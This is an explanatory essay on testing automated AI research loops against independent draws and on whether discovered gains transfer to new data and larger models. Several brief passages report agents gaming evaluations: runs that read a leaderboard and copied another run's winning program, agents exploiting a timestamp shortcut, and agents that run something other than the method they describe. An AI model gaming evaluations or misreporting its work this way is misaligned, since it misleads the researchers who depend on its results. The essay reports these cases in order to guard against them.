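A research loop shows the agent earlier results so that it can improve on them. To find out whether this helps, researchers can ask the same model for candidates from scratch, never show it a score, and keep the best. If the loop scores $K$ candidates, its advantage is

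$$A = \mathbb{E}[\text{best score in the loop}] - \mathbb{E}[\max(X_1, \dots, X_K)]$$

where $X_1, \dots, X_K$ are the scores of $K$ independent candidates from the same model and prompt. If $A$ is zero or negative, the iteration added nothing. Comparing the loop's best candidate with the average draw would be unfair, since the best of many draws beats the average without any learning.

Researchers first tested this in architecture search. In *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, Li and Talwalkar (2019) tried random designs and stopped training the unpromising ones early. Their best design had an error rate of 2.85% on CIFAR-10, against a published 2.89% for ENAS, a leading search method. DARTS, another method, still did better. Li and Talwalkar also checked 12 recent papers and found that none had released everything needed to reproduce its results exactly.

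Yang and colleagues used an easier baseline, the average random design, but the eight search methods still did worse than it in 13 of 40 combinations of method and dataset. Most of the performance came from the design of the search space. When they trained 214 random designs from a popular search space, all of them scored between 96.2% and 97.6%.

*Best Practices for Scientific Research on Neural Architecture Search* (2019) recommended comparing every new method with both the average random design and the best of many random designs. Some later searches did beat random designs. *NAS-FAS* (2020), which looked for networks that detect fake faces, reported beating the average random design in all four of its search spaces. However, *Bilevel Optimization for Neural Architecture Search* (2026) still describes random search as often matching or surpassing structured methods on a fixed budget.

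Gideoni and colleagues applied the test to language models that repeatedly rewrite programs. On nine mathematical problems, with $20 for each, independent draws matched or beat an elaborate system called ShinkaEvolve on four. A slightly more complex baseline, which showed the model a random selection of earlier programs that had run without errors, matched or beat it on six. ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem, so luck could have changed some of these results. In ten Kaggle competitions, independent draws matched or beat the AIDE agent in only two, while the baseline with earlier programs did so in six. Showing the model earlier programs seems to have helped in the competitions, even though they weren't chosen by score.

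The methods being compared have to get the same prompt. ShinkaEvolve found the best known circle packing in all three runs with expert hints in the prompt, but in one of three without them. The formulation of the problem can matter even more. On one of the nine problems, where lower is better, every method improved the known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. After the researchers reformulated the problem by hand, every method reached 0.3482.

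Iteration helps on some tasks. In *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling*, Beck, Ogren and Kobren (2026) compared having a model repeatedly edit the best program so far with having it repeatedly edit the original program, using the same number of attempts. Editing the best program did clearly better on circle packing but made no significant difference on a problem about sets of numbers. *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) searched for programs that control mobile networks, with 64 proposals per run. Prompting alone gained little after the first few proposals, while evolutionary search kept improving.

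A comparison at one budget can also be misleading. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution or Illusion?*, tested three search strategies on five tasks and found that the ranking changed with the budget. On one task, the strategy that did worst with one starting point did best with forty.

### The Little Scientist

In *The Little Scientist*, Smith (2026) combined ablations with independent draws. In his system, an agent running on the language model GLM-4.7 had to write a program that finds the short DNA patterns to which particular proteins bind. The agent follows the scientific method. It writes a hypothesis, predicts a score, changes the program, runs it and explains any difference from the prediction. When progress stalls, another agent suggests a new way of looking at the problem.

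The system had already produced a good program, and Smith wanted to know which parts of it were responsible. Before collecting any data, he registered a plan to remove them one at a time. Each of the ten versions eventually had ten runs of at least 15 rounds, scored on 15 synthetic datasets. He also collected independent draws and estimated the expected best of 15 by resampling them 5,000 times. The table uses 88 draws made with the prompt of the version that had no scientific procedure:

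| Version | Average best score after 15 rounds | Compared with the best of 15 draws |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal prompt with only the last attempt | 0.890 | Better |
| Full procedure without explaining failed predictions | 0.854 | Better |
| No procedure, but with record files | 0.850 | Better |
| Full procedure without notes on causes | 0.849 | Unclear |
| No procedure | 0.846 | No difference |
| *Best of 15 independent draws* | *0.846* | |
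| Full procedure without predictions | 0.843 | Unclear |
| Full procedure with only an overall score as feedback | 0.832 | Worse |
| No procedure, with only an overall score as feedback | 0.811 | Worse |
| Full procedure with a compulsory worksheet | 0.807 | Worse |
| Full procedure | 0.794 | Worse |

Seven of the ten versions failed to beat independent draws. Only the minimal version was clearly better than another 114 draws made with the full procedure's prompt. The full procedure used about 111 million tokens per run, compared with 15 million for 15 draws. The full procedure would have looked useful if compared with the average draw from its own prompt, which scored 0.764.

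The minimal version's lead is harder to interpret because Smith made no independent draws with its prompt, so the lead could come from the shorter prompt instead of the iteration. The evidence about individual components is also weak. With ten runs each, a comparison between two versions could reliably detect only differences of about 0.063 or more, and most of the differences that Smith attributes to single components were 0.01 to 0.04. He had registered a prediction that removing parts would not improve the score. It did, so he reports the improvement as exploratory. He also added several versions after the study began, including the minimal one, and recorded each change with its date.

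Even the independent draws needed protection from leaks. Two of them read the study's leaderboard and copied another run's winning program, so Smith deleted all 36 runs from that period.

### When the search score and the full benchmark disagree

Smith then scored 256 saved programs from the loops and 197 independent draws on a fuller benchmark of 53 real proteins. The best program from a loop scored 0.8774 and the best draw scored 0.8757. The minimal version's best program scored 0.8740, so it lost the large lead it had on the synthetic data. Each top score is the highest of many on the same benchmark, so both are probably a little inflated. They suggest that loops and draws can reach about the same level, but they don't show that a typical loop is as good as a typical draw.

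In one run without the scientific procedure, an early program scored 0.816 on the full benchmark and a later one scored 0.844. The agent kept raising its score on the synthetic data, eventually above 1.0, but the full-benchmark score fell to 0.699. A team that kept only the final program would have lost most of the run's progress.

Selection can do this damage even without iteration. Smith simulated picking the draw with the highest synthetic score from pools of different sizes. With draws from the full procedure's prompt, the chosen program's full-benchmark score fell as the pool grew, because the draw with the highest synthetic score did very badly on the real proteins. The draws from the other prompt included no such program, and the score rose and then levelled off. The fall therefore depends heavily on one bad program, but a larger pool is more likely to contain such a program, and picking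 the highest synthetic score will select it. Finalists still need to be checked on other data when independent draws replace a loop.

The highest full-benchmark score in the study, 0.882, came from an evolutionary search that Smith ran for comparison. Two repeats of the same set-up gave 0.805 and 0.702. These results come from one author and one task, and the main experiment used a single language model, so they don't establish that iteration is useless in automated research generally.

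### A useless search can find a useful method

Whether the search procedure added anything is a separate question from whether the method it found does anything, and the two need different comparisons. Independent draws test the search, while a fairly tuned baseline, ablations and scrambled inputs test the method.

The procedure that produced Smith's original program, DALE, did worse than independent draws in the ablation study. Yet on data for 132 proteins, DALE scored 0.842 on average, compared with 0.803 for STREME, a standard tool, and ran 11 times faster. The agent had received feedback on 15 of those proteins during development. Without them, DALE scored 0.837 and STREME 0.797, so tuning on those proteins does not explain the lead. There is good reason to try DALE for finding DNA patterns, even though the ablation gives little reason to copy the procedure when building a research agent.

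A search can also beat independent draws on the testbed because it is better at exploiting the testbed's quirks, and the method it finds may then lose to a simple baseline elsewhere. In that case, the search's win over independent draws is not a reason to keep the method. If the search doesn't beat independent draws but its method beats a fair baseline, a team can keep the method and use independent draws next time, since they take fewer resources.

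## Does the gain hold for other datasets and larger models?

A method can produce a real gain that still depends on something only its testbed has. Researchers have to try the method on new data and other models to find out whether it does. Experiments so far suggest that results on small models predict fairly well how options will rank on larger ones. The size of a gain is harder to predict, and it can depend on how researchers adjust the method's settings for the larger model.

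### Why held-out data can share the testbed's quirks

A method's gain can depend on a feature of the data, the model or the training setup, such as how many examples go into each update. A new test reveals this dependence only if it lacks that feature. In Anthropic's April study, the harder mathematics and coding problems still contained the patterns that the agents had exploited.

In *Moving Generality from Model to Modeler*, Chen, Zeng and Barros (2026) found a clear example in industrial fault diagnosis. For each of 24 public datasets, they gave agents data from some machines and two hours to write a program that would work on other machines, which the agents never saw. A score of 50 means the program made half as many errors as a simple baseline, and 100 means no errors.

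One dataset came from air-handling units, which ventilate buildings. The people who collected it had introduced faults into all the units on the same schedule, so the time of a reading revealed whether the unit was faulty. Most of the leading agents used this shortcut, and testing on the hidden units couldn't reveal it because those units shared the schedule. When the researchers shifted each unit's clock by a random amount and reran the finished programs, scores of up to 86 fell to about 18 or less.

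An agent can pick up such a quirk without looking for it. Building engineers routinely include the hour and the day of the week in their models. When agents had to plan a program before seeing any data, plans with these inputs scored up to 37 on this dataset, while those without them scored at most 16.

The way a field measures success can also be part of the testbed. Researchers who predict how many flight cycles remain before a jet engine fails often count any number above 125 as 125. Chen, Zeng and Barros had an agent implement four published methods under this convention, and three of the methods had average errors of 14 to 19 cycles, close to the published figures. When the agent implemented all four to predict the true remaining life, they were off by 31 to 37 cycles on the same engines.

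A dataset that other people collected in another way is therefore a stronger test than a new split by the testbed's own builders.

### Three meanings of "the gain holds"

Let $G_A(m)$ be the gain of method $m$ on testbed A and $G_B(m)$ its gain in another setting, B. People who say that a gain holds in B may mean any of three things:

- **The gain is about the same size.** The two gains differ by no more than a margin $d$ chosen beforehand, so $|G_B(m) - G_A(m)| \leq d$.
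- **The ranking is the same.** If one method beats another on A, it also beats it on B.
- **There is still a useful gain.** $G_B(m)$ is at least $u$, the smallest gain worth having.

Suppose one method gains 4 points on the testbed and another gains 2. If the first gains 1 point on the new data and the second loses 1, the ranking has held, but the first method helps much less than it did and the second now does harm. If they lose 1 and 3 points instead, the ranking has still held, even though both methods now do harm.

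A team deciding which candidates to try on a larger model mainly needs the ranking to hold, while one deciding whether to adopt a method needs a useful gain in its own setting. Someone using the testbed result to forecast savings needs the size of the gain to hold. That is the hardest of the three to establish, because a noisy experiment may find no significant difference between gains of 4 points and 1 point. To show that the size holds, the confidence interval for the difference between the two gains has to lie within the margin for treating them as equal.

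### Testing on several datasets and model families

One new dataset is weak evidence about the next. Suppose a method gains 1.5 points on average across eight new datasets, and the individual gains have a standard deviation of 2 points. The average has a standard error of $2/\sqrt{8} \approx 0.7$, so the method probably helps on average. But the uncertainty about a ninth dataset of the same kind is much larger:

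$$2\sqrt{1 + \frac{1}{8}} \approx 2.1$$

The method has roughly a one in four chance of making results worse on a new dataset. If the gains vary mainly because the datasets differ, adding test examples to the same eight won't reduce that chance.

Testing on several model families matters for the same reason. For example, rewards assigned by coin flip helped one Qwen model far more than Llama or OLMo models. Testing only two sizes of Qwen might have missed this difference, since models in a family often share training data.

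Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi (2026), in *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, tested how well improvements carry over to new tasks. They used three tools that automatically rewrite an agent's instructions or code. Each tool improved the same agent on 12 difficult computing tasks, and the researchers then added 10 new ones. The agent had two attempts at each task:

| Version of the agent | Successes on the 12 old tasks (24 attempts) | Successes on the 10 new tasks (20 attempts) |
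|---|---|---|
| Original | 15 | 10 |
| Improved by GEPA | 17 | 7 |
| Improved by Meta Harness | 16 | 14 |
| Improved by RELAI-VCL | 19 | 13 |

Wang and colleagues mostly report the new tasks pooled with the old ones, so most figures in the last column are the pooled results minus the old ones. In the pooled results, GEPA's agent has one fewer success than the original agent (24 against 25), but on the new tasks alone it has three fewer.

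Meta Harness brought the smallest improvement on the old tasks and the largest on the new ones, so the old tasks poorly predicted the ranking on the new ones. But there were only ten new tasks, so luck could account for much of this. The original agent also did worse on the new tasks, which seem to be harder. If the researchers hadn't run it on those tasks, they might have taken a lower score to mean that the gain had disappeared.

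The edits support the view that GEPA overfitted. Its instructions grew from 5 lines to 103, mostly lessons about individual tasks, while Meta Harness made general repairs to the agent's code. RELAI-VCL rejects any edit that breaks a task the agent could already solve. Wang and colleagues, who work for the company that makes RELAI-VCL, suggest that this filters out narrow shortcuts. But the three tools could edit different parts of the agent, so the comparison doesn't show that the filter caused the difference in results.

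### When an agent throws away the more general solution

An agent may find a solution that works more widely and then replace it with one that fits the testbed better. Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, describe how Kimi K3 did this while searching for the formula behind a set of noisy measurements. They scored formulas by $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always predicting the average and negative for anything worse. The hidden test averaged two scores, one for inputs within the range of the training data and one for inputs beyond it.

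| Formula | $R^2$ on development data | $R^2$ on the hidden test |
|---|---|---|
| Simple formula, found after 7 minutes | 0.961 | 0.593 |
| Formula with added corrections, which the agent submitted | 0.99979 | −1.354 |

The development data covered the same range as the training data, so they could not show how well a formula worked outside that range. If the submitted formula was perfect within the range, it must have scored about −3.7 outside it. The agent could have kept the more extreme inputs out of training and used them to choose between the two formulas.

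In another case, GPT-5.6-Sol lowered its error in forecasting energy data from 0.453 to 0.417 on the development data, but its error on the hidden data rose from 0.545 to 1.049. Qin and colleagues picked both examples as illustrations, so the cases don't show how often this happens.

### Two searches and two testbeds

When a method gains 3 points on testbed A and 0.8 on testbed B, it may depend on A, or B may simply leave less room for improvement. A crossed design can separate these explanations. One search runs on A and another on B, and researchers then test both winners on both testbeds. The figures in the table are invented:

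| | A's winner on A | A's winner on B | B's winner on A | B's winner on B | Home advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both methods are general | 3.0 | 2.6 | 2.7 | 3.1 | 0.4 |
| Each method is specific to its testbed | 3.0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 3.1 | 2.9 |
| Both are general, but B is harder to improve | 3.0 | 0.8 | 2.4 | 1.0 | 0.4 |

The home advantage is the average gain on a method's own testbed minus the average gain on the other one:

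$$H = \frac{G_A(a) + G_B(b)}{2} - \frac{G_B(a) + G_A(b)}{2}$$

where $a$ is the winner from A and $b$ the winner from B. In the last row, A's winner loses nearly three quarters of its gain when it moves to B. But a search on B itself found only 1.0 points, so A's winner achieves most of what that search could find.

One method may also be general while the other is not. If A's winner gains 3.0 points on A and 2.6 on B, while B's winner gains 0.1 on A and 3.1 on B, the home advantage is 1.7. That figure describes neither method well, so the individual results matter as much as the summary.

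All four gains have to come from fresh data and fresh seeds. Otherwise the winner's curse inflates the two home results and creates an apparent home advantage even for general methods. If the four gains have independent standard errors of 0.5 points, the home advantage also has a standard error of 0.5. This standard error reflects uncertainty about these two winners only. Another search on A might find a different kind of method, so a conclusion about searches in general requires several searches on each testbed.

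Anthropic's August experiment on jailbreaks, with three teams searching on different benchmarks, came close to this design.

A crossed design can still miss a flaw that both testbeds share. If the same people built both testbeds in the same way, two methods that exploit the same flaw will seem to generalize.

### Do small models rank training data correctly?

In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) measured how well small models predict which training data will work best for a larger one. They trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on each of 25 text collections. For every pair of collections, they checked whether the one that produced the better small model also produced the better billion-parameter model, with scores averaged over three seeds and ten benchmarks.

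Comparing collections with 150-million-parameter models gave the right order in about 80% of the 300 pairs, where guessing would get 50%. Around 60 pairs came out in the wrong order. Under the simple assumption that compute grows with the square of model size, a model this small takes about 2% of the large model's compute.

A search may do worse than 80% when choosing among its finalists, which is the choice that matters most. The 300 pairs include comparisons between good and poor collections, which are easy to rank, but finalists are often close in quality. It therefore makes sense to try several finalists on the larger model instead of only the top one.

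The benchmark also matters. Small models predicted the results on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, with very little compute, but even fairly large ones were unreliable for BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. This is partly because a small model may get a question wrong whichever data it trained on, though the probability it assigns to the right answer can still rise. When Magnusson and colleagues compared small models by these probabilities, they could predict more than 80% of comparisons on five benchmarks with 0.01% of the large model's compute.

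### Does a faster optimiser stay faster?

An optimiser is the algorithm that adjusts a model's parameters during training. AdamW has long been the standard one for language models, and many papers report that a new optimiser trains up to twice as fast. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, compared AdamW with ten alternatives on models of 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. For each model size $N$, they fitted a curve to AdamW's loss after training on $D$ tokens:

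$$\hat{L}_N(D) = \alpha_N D^{-B_N} + \beta_N$$

If a new optimiser reaches some loss after 10 billion tokens and the curve puts AdamW there after 14 billion, the speedup is 1.4.

Weak baselines explained much of the published advantage of alternatives to AdamW. Changing only the learning rate in a popular AdamW recipe made training up to twice as fast. The best alternatives were about 1.4 times as fast as well-tuned AdamW on the smallest model and 1.1 times as fast on the largest. At 1.2 billion parameters, their lower loss no longer led to better benchmark results. AdamW averaged 67.2%, and Muon, one of the best alternatives, averaged 67.0%.

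The ranking of optimisers also changed. Muon was best with moderate amounts of training data, but Soap and Kron overtook it at eight times the standard amount for a model's size. In a competing study, Semenov and colleagues found that another optimiser, Mars, beat Muon. Wen, Hall and colleagues suspect that this was largely because Semenov and colleagues processed less text per update than they did (at most 100,000 tokens in the most thoroughly tuned experiments, compared with at least 400,000). Mars reduces the noise in updates, which helps most when each update uses little text.

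Lion, one of the ten alternatives, came from an automated search. Its discoverers reported in 2023 that it outperformed Adam, AdamW's predecessor, on a wide range of tasks. Wen, Hall and colleagues found that it trained at most 5% more slowly than AdamW and sometimes slightly faster, but that it became slower relative to AdamW as models grew. It needs less memory than AdamW, so it may still be useful when memory is limited.

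### Extending the trend to larger models

Researchers who have results at several model sizes can fit a trend and extend it to a model they haven't trained. Wen, Hall and colleagues did this with 16 runs and predicted that Muon would be slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters.

Such predictions depend on the shape of the curve. Two curves can both fit speedups of 1.4 at 130 million parameters and 1.1 at 1.2 billion exactly, yet lead to different conclusions about whether the method still helps at 7 billion. If the speedup falls by the same amount each time the model grows tenfold, it drops below 1 at about 2.5 billion parameters and reaches 0.86 at 7 billion. If the part of the speedup above 1 instead shrinks by the same factor with each tenfold increase, the speedup at 7 billion is 1.03.

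More sizes make it easier to tell such curves apart. Researchers can also fit the trend without the largest model they have trained and check how well it predicts that model's result. Even then, training models at several sizes to fit a trend may not be the best use of compute. Magnusson and colleagues tried eight ways of extrapolating from several sizes, and none chose training data better than ranking the datasets at one size with the same compute.

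### How retuning changes the claim

Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, found no such decline. Muon, Soap and a third optimiser, Shampoo, were each about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW at every size from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The difference was in the settings, because the best learning rate changes as a model gets wider. For Adam, doubling the width calls for roughly half the learning rate. Qiu and colleagues worked out such rules for each optimiser and reduced weight decay, which keeps parameters small, in proportion to width. When they left the settings unscaled, the speedup quickly disappeared.

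Small errors in tuning can have this effect because loss falls so slowly as compute grows. If loss is proportional to $C^{-\alpha}$, where $C$ is compute, then

$$\frac{dC}{C} = -\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\frac{dL}{L}$$

Qiu and colleagues cite estimates of $\alpha$ as low as 0.05. At that value, a speedup of 1.4 lowers the loss by only about 1.7% and a speedup of 1.1 by 0.5%. Slightly poor settings on the larger model could therefore account for the whole difference.

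This doesn't prove that Wen, Hall and colleagues tuned Muon badly. They too adjusted the settings for each model size, using trends fitted to smaller models. At 1.2 billion parameters, they found that the predicted settings for AdamW did almost as well as those from a full search, but they describe no such check for Muon. They also trained on up to eight times the standard amount of data, whereas Qiu and colleagues scaled data and model size together to make the best use of compute. Comparing both ways of choosing settings on the same data could help settle the dispute.

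Whether retuning is fair depends on the claim:

- If researchers keep every setting fixed, success shows that the recipe works in the new setting as it stands.
- If they adjust the settings by a rule chosen beforehand, success shows that the method and the rule work together. This suits very large models, which are too expensive to tune directly.
- If they search for new settings, success shows that the method can work with that much tuning.

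In all three cases, the baseline needs the same treatment, and the final comparison needs data that wasn't used to choose the settings. Researchers also have to decide what counts as a setting. If an agent is allowed to rewrite the method for the new dataset or model, success is stronger evidence of the agent's ability than of the original method's merit.

### Twenty changes on a deeper model

In March 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had an agent spend two days improving how a small language model was trained. *The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 changes that helped. Karpathy then applied all 20 to a larger model, which trained 11% faster. *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (gu-log, 2026) adds that the small model had depth 12 and the larger one depth 24. The time needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, fell from 2.02 to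 1.80 hours.

This is evidence of a useful gain on a larger model, but it doesn't show that the gain is the same size, because the agent selected changes that lowered the small model's loss, while Karpathy measured the larger model's training time. The result also covers all 20 changes together, so some may have done nothing at depth 24, and a few may have slowed training. Each change contributed only about half a percent on average, so researchers would probably have to test them in groups to see any effect above the noise.

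Both models belong to Karpathy's nanochat project, so the test is weak evidence about other model families. One of the project's rules partly addresses this problem. According to a copy of its documentation on Mintlify, a new record counts only if the change is likely to work at other depths and is not just tuned for one size.

Karpathy expects the major AI laboratories to have agents tune small models and move the most promising ideas to larger and larger ones. Each step would also select for methods that scale. But the search would use the results at each size to choose methods, so the winner would still need a fresh comparison at the largest size.

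### Predicting the gain before the transfer

If researchers know which feature a method relies on, they can measure that feature in the target setting and predict the gain before they try the method there.

Take the rule that filters misleading examples, and suppose researchers think it works by removing wrong labels. They could test this in four steps, shown here with invented numbers:

1. Vary the feature on the testbed. Corrupt or correct some labels so that 5%, 10% or 20% are wrong, and measure the gain each time. Suppose the filter gains 1.25, 2.5 and 5 points, or a quarter of a point for each percentage point of wrong labels.
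2. Measure the feature in the target data. People check 500 randomly chosen labels and find 10 wrong. That is 2%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.1% to 3.6%.
3. Write down the prediction. The filter should gain about 0.5 points on the target data, and probably between 0.3 and 0.9.
4. Run the filter on the target data and compare.

If the smallest useful gain is one point, the team can stop after the third step without training a large model. If the filter gains 0.5 points as predicted, that supports the explanation, and the team knows to look for data with more wrong labels. If the target data contain 10% wrong labels and the filter still gains nothing, the cause cannot be a lack of wrong labels. The larger model may be robust to wrong labels without the filter, or the engineers may have made a mistake.

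The first step matters because a method can seem to depend on one feature when it actually depends on another that occurs with it. For example, datasets with many wrong labels may also be small, and the filter may only help on small datasets. Changing only the labels separates the two effects. Shifting the clocks in the air-handling data served the same purpose, because it removed the shared schedule but left the machines' behaviour unchanged.

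The same approach would work in other cases. Researchers could vary only the amount of text per update to see whether Mars and Muon swap ranks. Anthropic's researchers could have checked the accuracy of Claude Sonnet 4's own preferences before training it.

A prediction is less reliable when the target is outside the tested range. A label error rate of 2% is close to 5%, but a model a hundred times larger may behave differently in ways that no experiment on the testbed could reveal. Testing the prediction at one or two intermediate sizes would show whether it is starting to fail.

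## When does a failed transfer show that the method does not work?

A failed transfer counts strongly against a method only if the engineers implemented the method correctly and measured precisely enough to detect a useful gain. A few controls can check the implementation, and a short calculation can check the precision. The controls matter more when agents do the work, because agents often run something other than the method they describe. But a team can keep blaming the implementation indefinitely, so it needs a rule for when to stop.

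### Why a null result does not single out the method

When engineers apply the filtering rule to a large model and see no gain, they have tested the rule together with their code, their settings, the rule's ability to spot wrong labels in the new data, and the precision of their measurement. A fault in any of these can hide a real gain. The physicist Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that an experiment in physics always tests a hypothesis together with assumptions about the instruments and calculations, so a failed prediction shows that at least one of these is wrong, but not which.

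Bayes' rule gives a rough idea of how much this matters. Let $p$ be the probability, before the transfer, that the method gives a useful gain in the target setting. Let $c$ be the probability that the engineers carry it out properly, and $\pi$ the test's power, which is the probability that it detects the gain if they do. If a faulty transfer never shows a gain, and a worthless method shows one 2.5% of the time, then

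$$P(\text{works} \mid \text{no significant gain}) = \frac{p\,(1 - c\pi)}{p\,(1 - c\pi) + 0.975\,(1 - p)}$$

Suppose the method has a 50% chance of working, the engineers have a 60% chance of getting the transfer right, and the experiment has 80% power. After a null result, the method has a 35% chance of working. If controls raise the engineers' chance to 95% and extra seeds raise the power to 90%, a null result lowers the method's chance of working to 13%.

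*Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) calls interpreting a p-value of 0.05 or more as "no effect" one of the most widespread misinterpretations in science. Such a p-value can mean that there is no meaningful effect, or that the sample was too small or too noisy to reveal one.

### Five controls for a transfer

The easiest control is to reproduce the original gain in the new codebase by running the new code on the original proxy model and data. If the rule gained 2.5 points there in an earlier retest but gains nothing now, either the new code has a bug or the old gain came from some detail of the old code. *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021) reported that many published changes to the Transformer, the standard design for language models, brought no improvement in a shared setup. One possible explanation it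 gave was that the original gains relied on such details. The baseline's score also needs checking. Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, describe agents that went on to test a hypothesis even though their baseline scored 95% below established benchmarks, which made any comparison meaningless.

Next, the engineers run a positive control, a method known to help in the target setting, through the same training and evaluation. *Auditing Discovery Claims* (2026) explains that this is necessary because an audit that nothing passes produces the same table of results as an audit that cannot detect anything. The control's gain should be about as large as the one the team hopes to find, since a test that detects a ten-point improvement may still miss a one-point improvement.

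Positive controls can fail too. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) examined a test of whether features inside small language models matter for particular concepts. As a control, the researchers removed a direction in the model's activations that should have mattered, expecting this to harm predictions of the concept more than other predictions. In one layer of a 410-million-parameter model, it harmed the other predictions more for 93% of the features, so the test's failure to detect an effect there was not evidence against the test. The researchers relied on the control only in the two layers where it had worked, both in a smaller model. The test detected 79% of the effects in one of those layers and 100% in the other.

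The third control checks whether the signal that the method needs is present. For the filtering rule, the team could check 500 labels by hand and see whether the rule's scores separate the wrong ones from the right ones. Wen and colleagues found the signal lacking in Claude Sonnet 4, whose preference margins were too weak to correct many labels. If the signal is missing, the team can simulate a perfect one by correcting or removing every wrong label in a small part of the data by hand, then train on the result. If even that brings no gain, a better filter won't help.

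The method and the baseline then need equal tuning, because poor settings can create a gain or hide one. Xin (2026), in *Tune the Baseline First*, tested a version of the Muon optimiser that scales weight decay, measuring bits per byte, which is lower when a model predicts text better. When the new and old versions shared one setting, the new one was better by 0.035. After Xin tuned each version separately, the gain was 0.0026 (95% confidence interval 0.0018 to 0.0034). Xin also fitted a rule for the best settings on the two smallest models and applied it to the next size up. The predicted settings were off by a factor of 1.3 to 1.5, which raised bits per byte by up to 0.002. An error of that size in the new version alone would hide most of the real gain.

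Finally, someone who has not seen the original code can implement the method again from its description, as the reproducers did in the compression test with 32-token descriptions. This control takes the most work if people do it, but agents have greatly reduced that work. The description has to be complete, though. *IdeaAMBIG* (2026) tested 13 language models on research ideas that left out details an implementer needs, and found that the models struggled mainly to locate the gap. An implementer who doesn't notice a gap will fill it with a guess and may test a different method.

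### How much independent implementations differ

Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *The Implementation Lottery*, measured how much the result depends on who writes the program. They wrote short descriptions of ideas for classifying tabular data, such as removing uninformative features, and had agents implement them from scratch. The main comparison covered 18 tasks and used twelve separate programs for each idea. Among programs that an AI judge considered faithful to the description, the standard deviation of accuracy was about one point.

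They also picked the best-scoring program from an earlier batch and compared it with the fresh programs for the same idea. They did this for two kinds of agent, one with a tight limit on its steps and one with more freedom:

| Agent | Gain of the selected program (points) | Average gain of fresh programs (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Limited steps | 0.48 | 0.10 |
| More freedom | 0.80 | 0.35 |

The averages for fresh programs include some programs that crashed or strayed from the description. A few tasks also account for most of the difference, which was only about 0.03 points on the typical task. Still, a smaller gain from an independent implementation does not refute the idea, because the original program's gain was partly luck. A team that only needs the gain can often reuse the original code.

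Extra seeds don't reveal this kind of variation. Between 69% and 83% of the programs that ran successfully had exactly the same accuracy with all three seeds. If $\sigma_M$ is the standard deviation between programs and $\sigma_R$ the standard deviation between seeds, the average over $J$ programs with $K$ seeds each has the variance

$$\frac{\sigma_M^2}{J} + \frac{\sigma_R^2}{JK}$$

Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 1 point across programs that implement the same idea and 1.5 points across seeds, and the team can do nine training runs. Running one program with nine seeds gives a standard error of 1.12 points for the idea's average score. The error falls to 0.76 with three programs and three seeds each, and to 0.60 with nine programs and one seed each. When a training run takes days, having an agent write another program adds little time, so it makes sense to spread the runs over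 several programs once each has passed a check for bugs.

### How many seeds a fair test needs

Suppose a team expects a gain of $\delta = 2$ points, and scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of $\sigma = 1.5$ points. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, the number of seeds per arm (for the method, and again for the baseline) is

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2} = \frac{2 \times 7.85 \times 2.25}{4} \approx 8.8$$

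so the team needs about 9, or 10 if it has to estimate the standard deviation from the same runs. Halving the gain quadruples the number:

| True gain (points) | Seeds per arm for 80% power | Chance of detecting the gain with 3 seeds per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 37% |
| 1 | 36 | 13% |
| 0.5 | 142 | 7% |

The last column assumes that the team already knows the standard deviation, so the real chances are lower still.

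An inflated search score can lead a team to run too few seeds. If the search recorded a gain of 4 points, the formula gives only 3 seeds per arm. If 2 of those points were luck, the transfer has a 37% chance of detecting the real 2-point gain, and the team may conclude that a working method has failed. It is safer to run enough seeds to detect the smallest gain worth having.

### Ruling out a useful gain

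To conclude that a method has failed, a team has to show that any gain is too small to matter. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) describes a procedure for this called two one-sided tests. Researchers first choose the smallest effect they care about, say 1 point. One test checks whether the data rule out an effect of +1 or more, and the other checks whether they rule out −1 or less. If both effects are ruled out, the true effect is too small to matter in either direction. A team that is only deciding whether to drop a method needs just the first test, since it would drop a harmful method too.

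Suppose the transfer shows a gain of 0.5 points with a standard error of 0.6, which is what about 12 seeds per arm would give:

| Question | Calculation | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Do the data rule out zero gain? | $0.5 / 0.6 = 0.83$ standard errors | 0.40 (two-sided) |
| Do the data rule out a gain of 1 point? | $(1 - 0.5) / 0.6 = 0.83$ standard errors | 0.20 (one-sided) |

The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.7 to 1.7 points. The result is inconclusive because it is equally compatible with a worthless method and a useful one. If the estimate stayed at 0.5, the team would need a standard error below 0.30 to rule out a gain of 1 point, which would take about 49 seeds per arm. If the true gain is zero, 28 seeds per arm would give the team an 80% chance of ruling out a 1-point gain.

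The verdict depends on the chosen limit. If the method is worth using only for a gain of at least 2 points, the same data rule out a gain that large (p = 0.006), and the team can drop the method. Someone who sets the limit after seeing the result can therefore choose the verdict.

When researchers can't agree on the smallest useful gain, they can derive a limit from the original experiment. In 2015 the psychologist Uri Simonsohn proposed testing whether the effect is smaller than one the original study had a 33% chance of detecting. He called this approach "small telescopes", after an astronomer who reports a planet that their telescope was too weak to see. *Effects of tDCS on the attentional blink revisited*, a replication attempt in brain-stimulation research, used this limit and explains that if the effect is below it, the odds were at least two to one against the original study detecting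 it. In that case the original evidence was not very convincing, though the effect may still exist.

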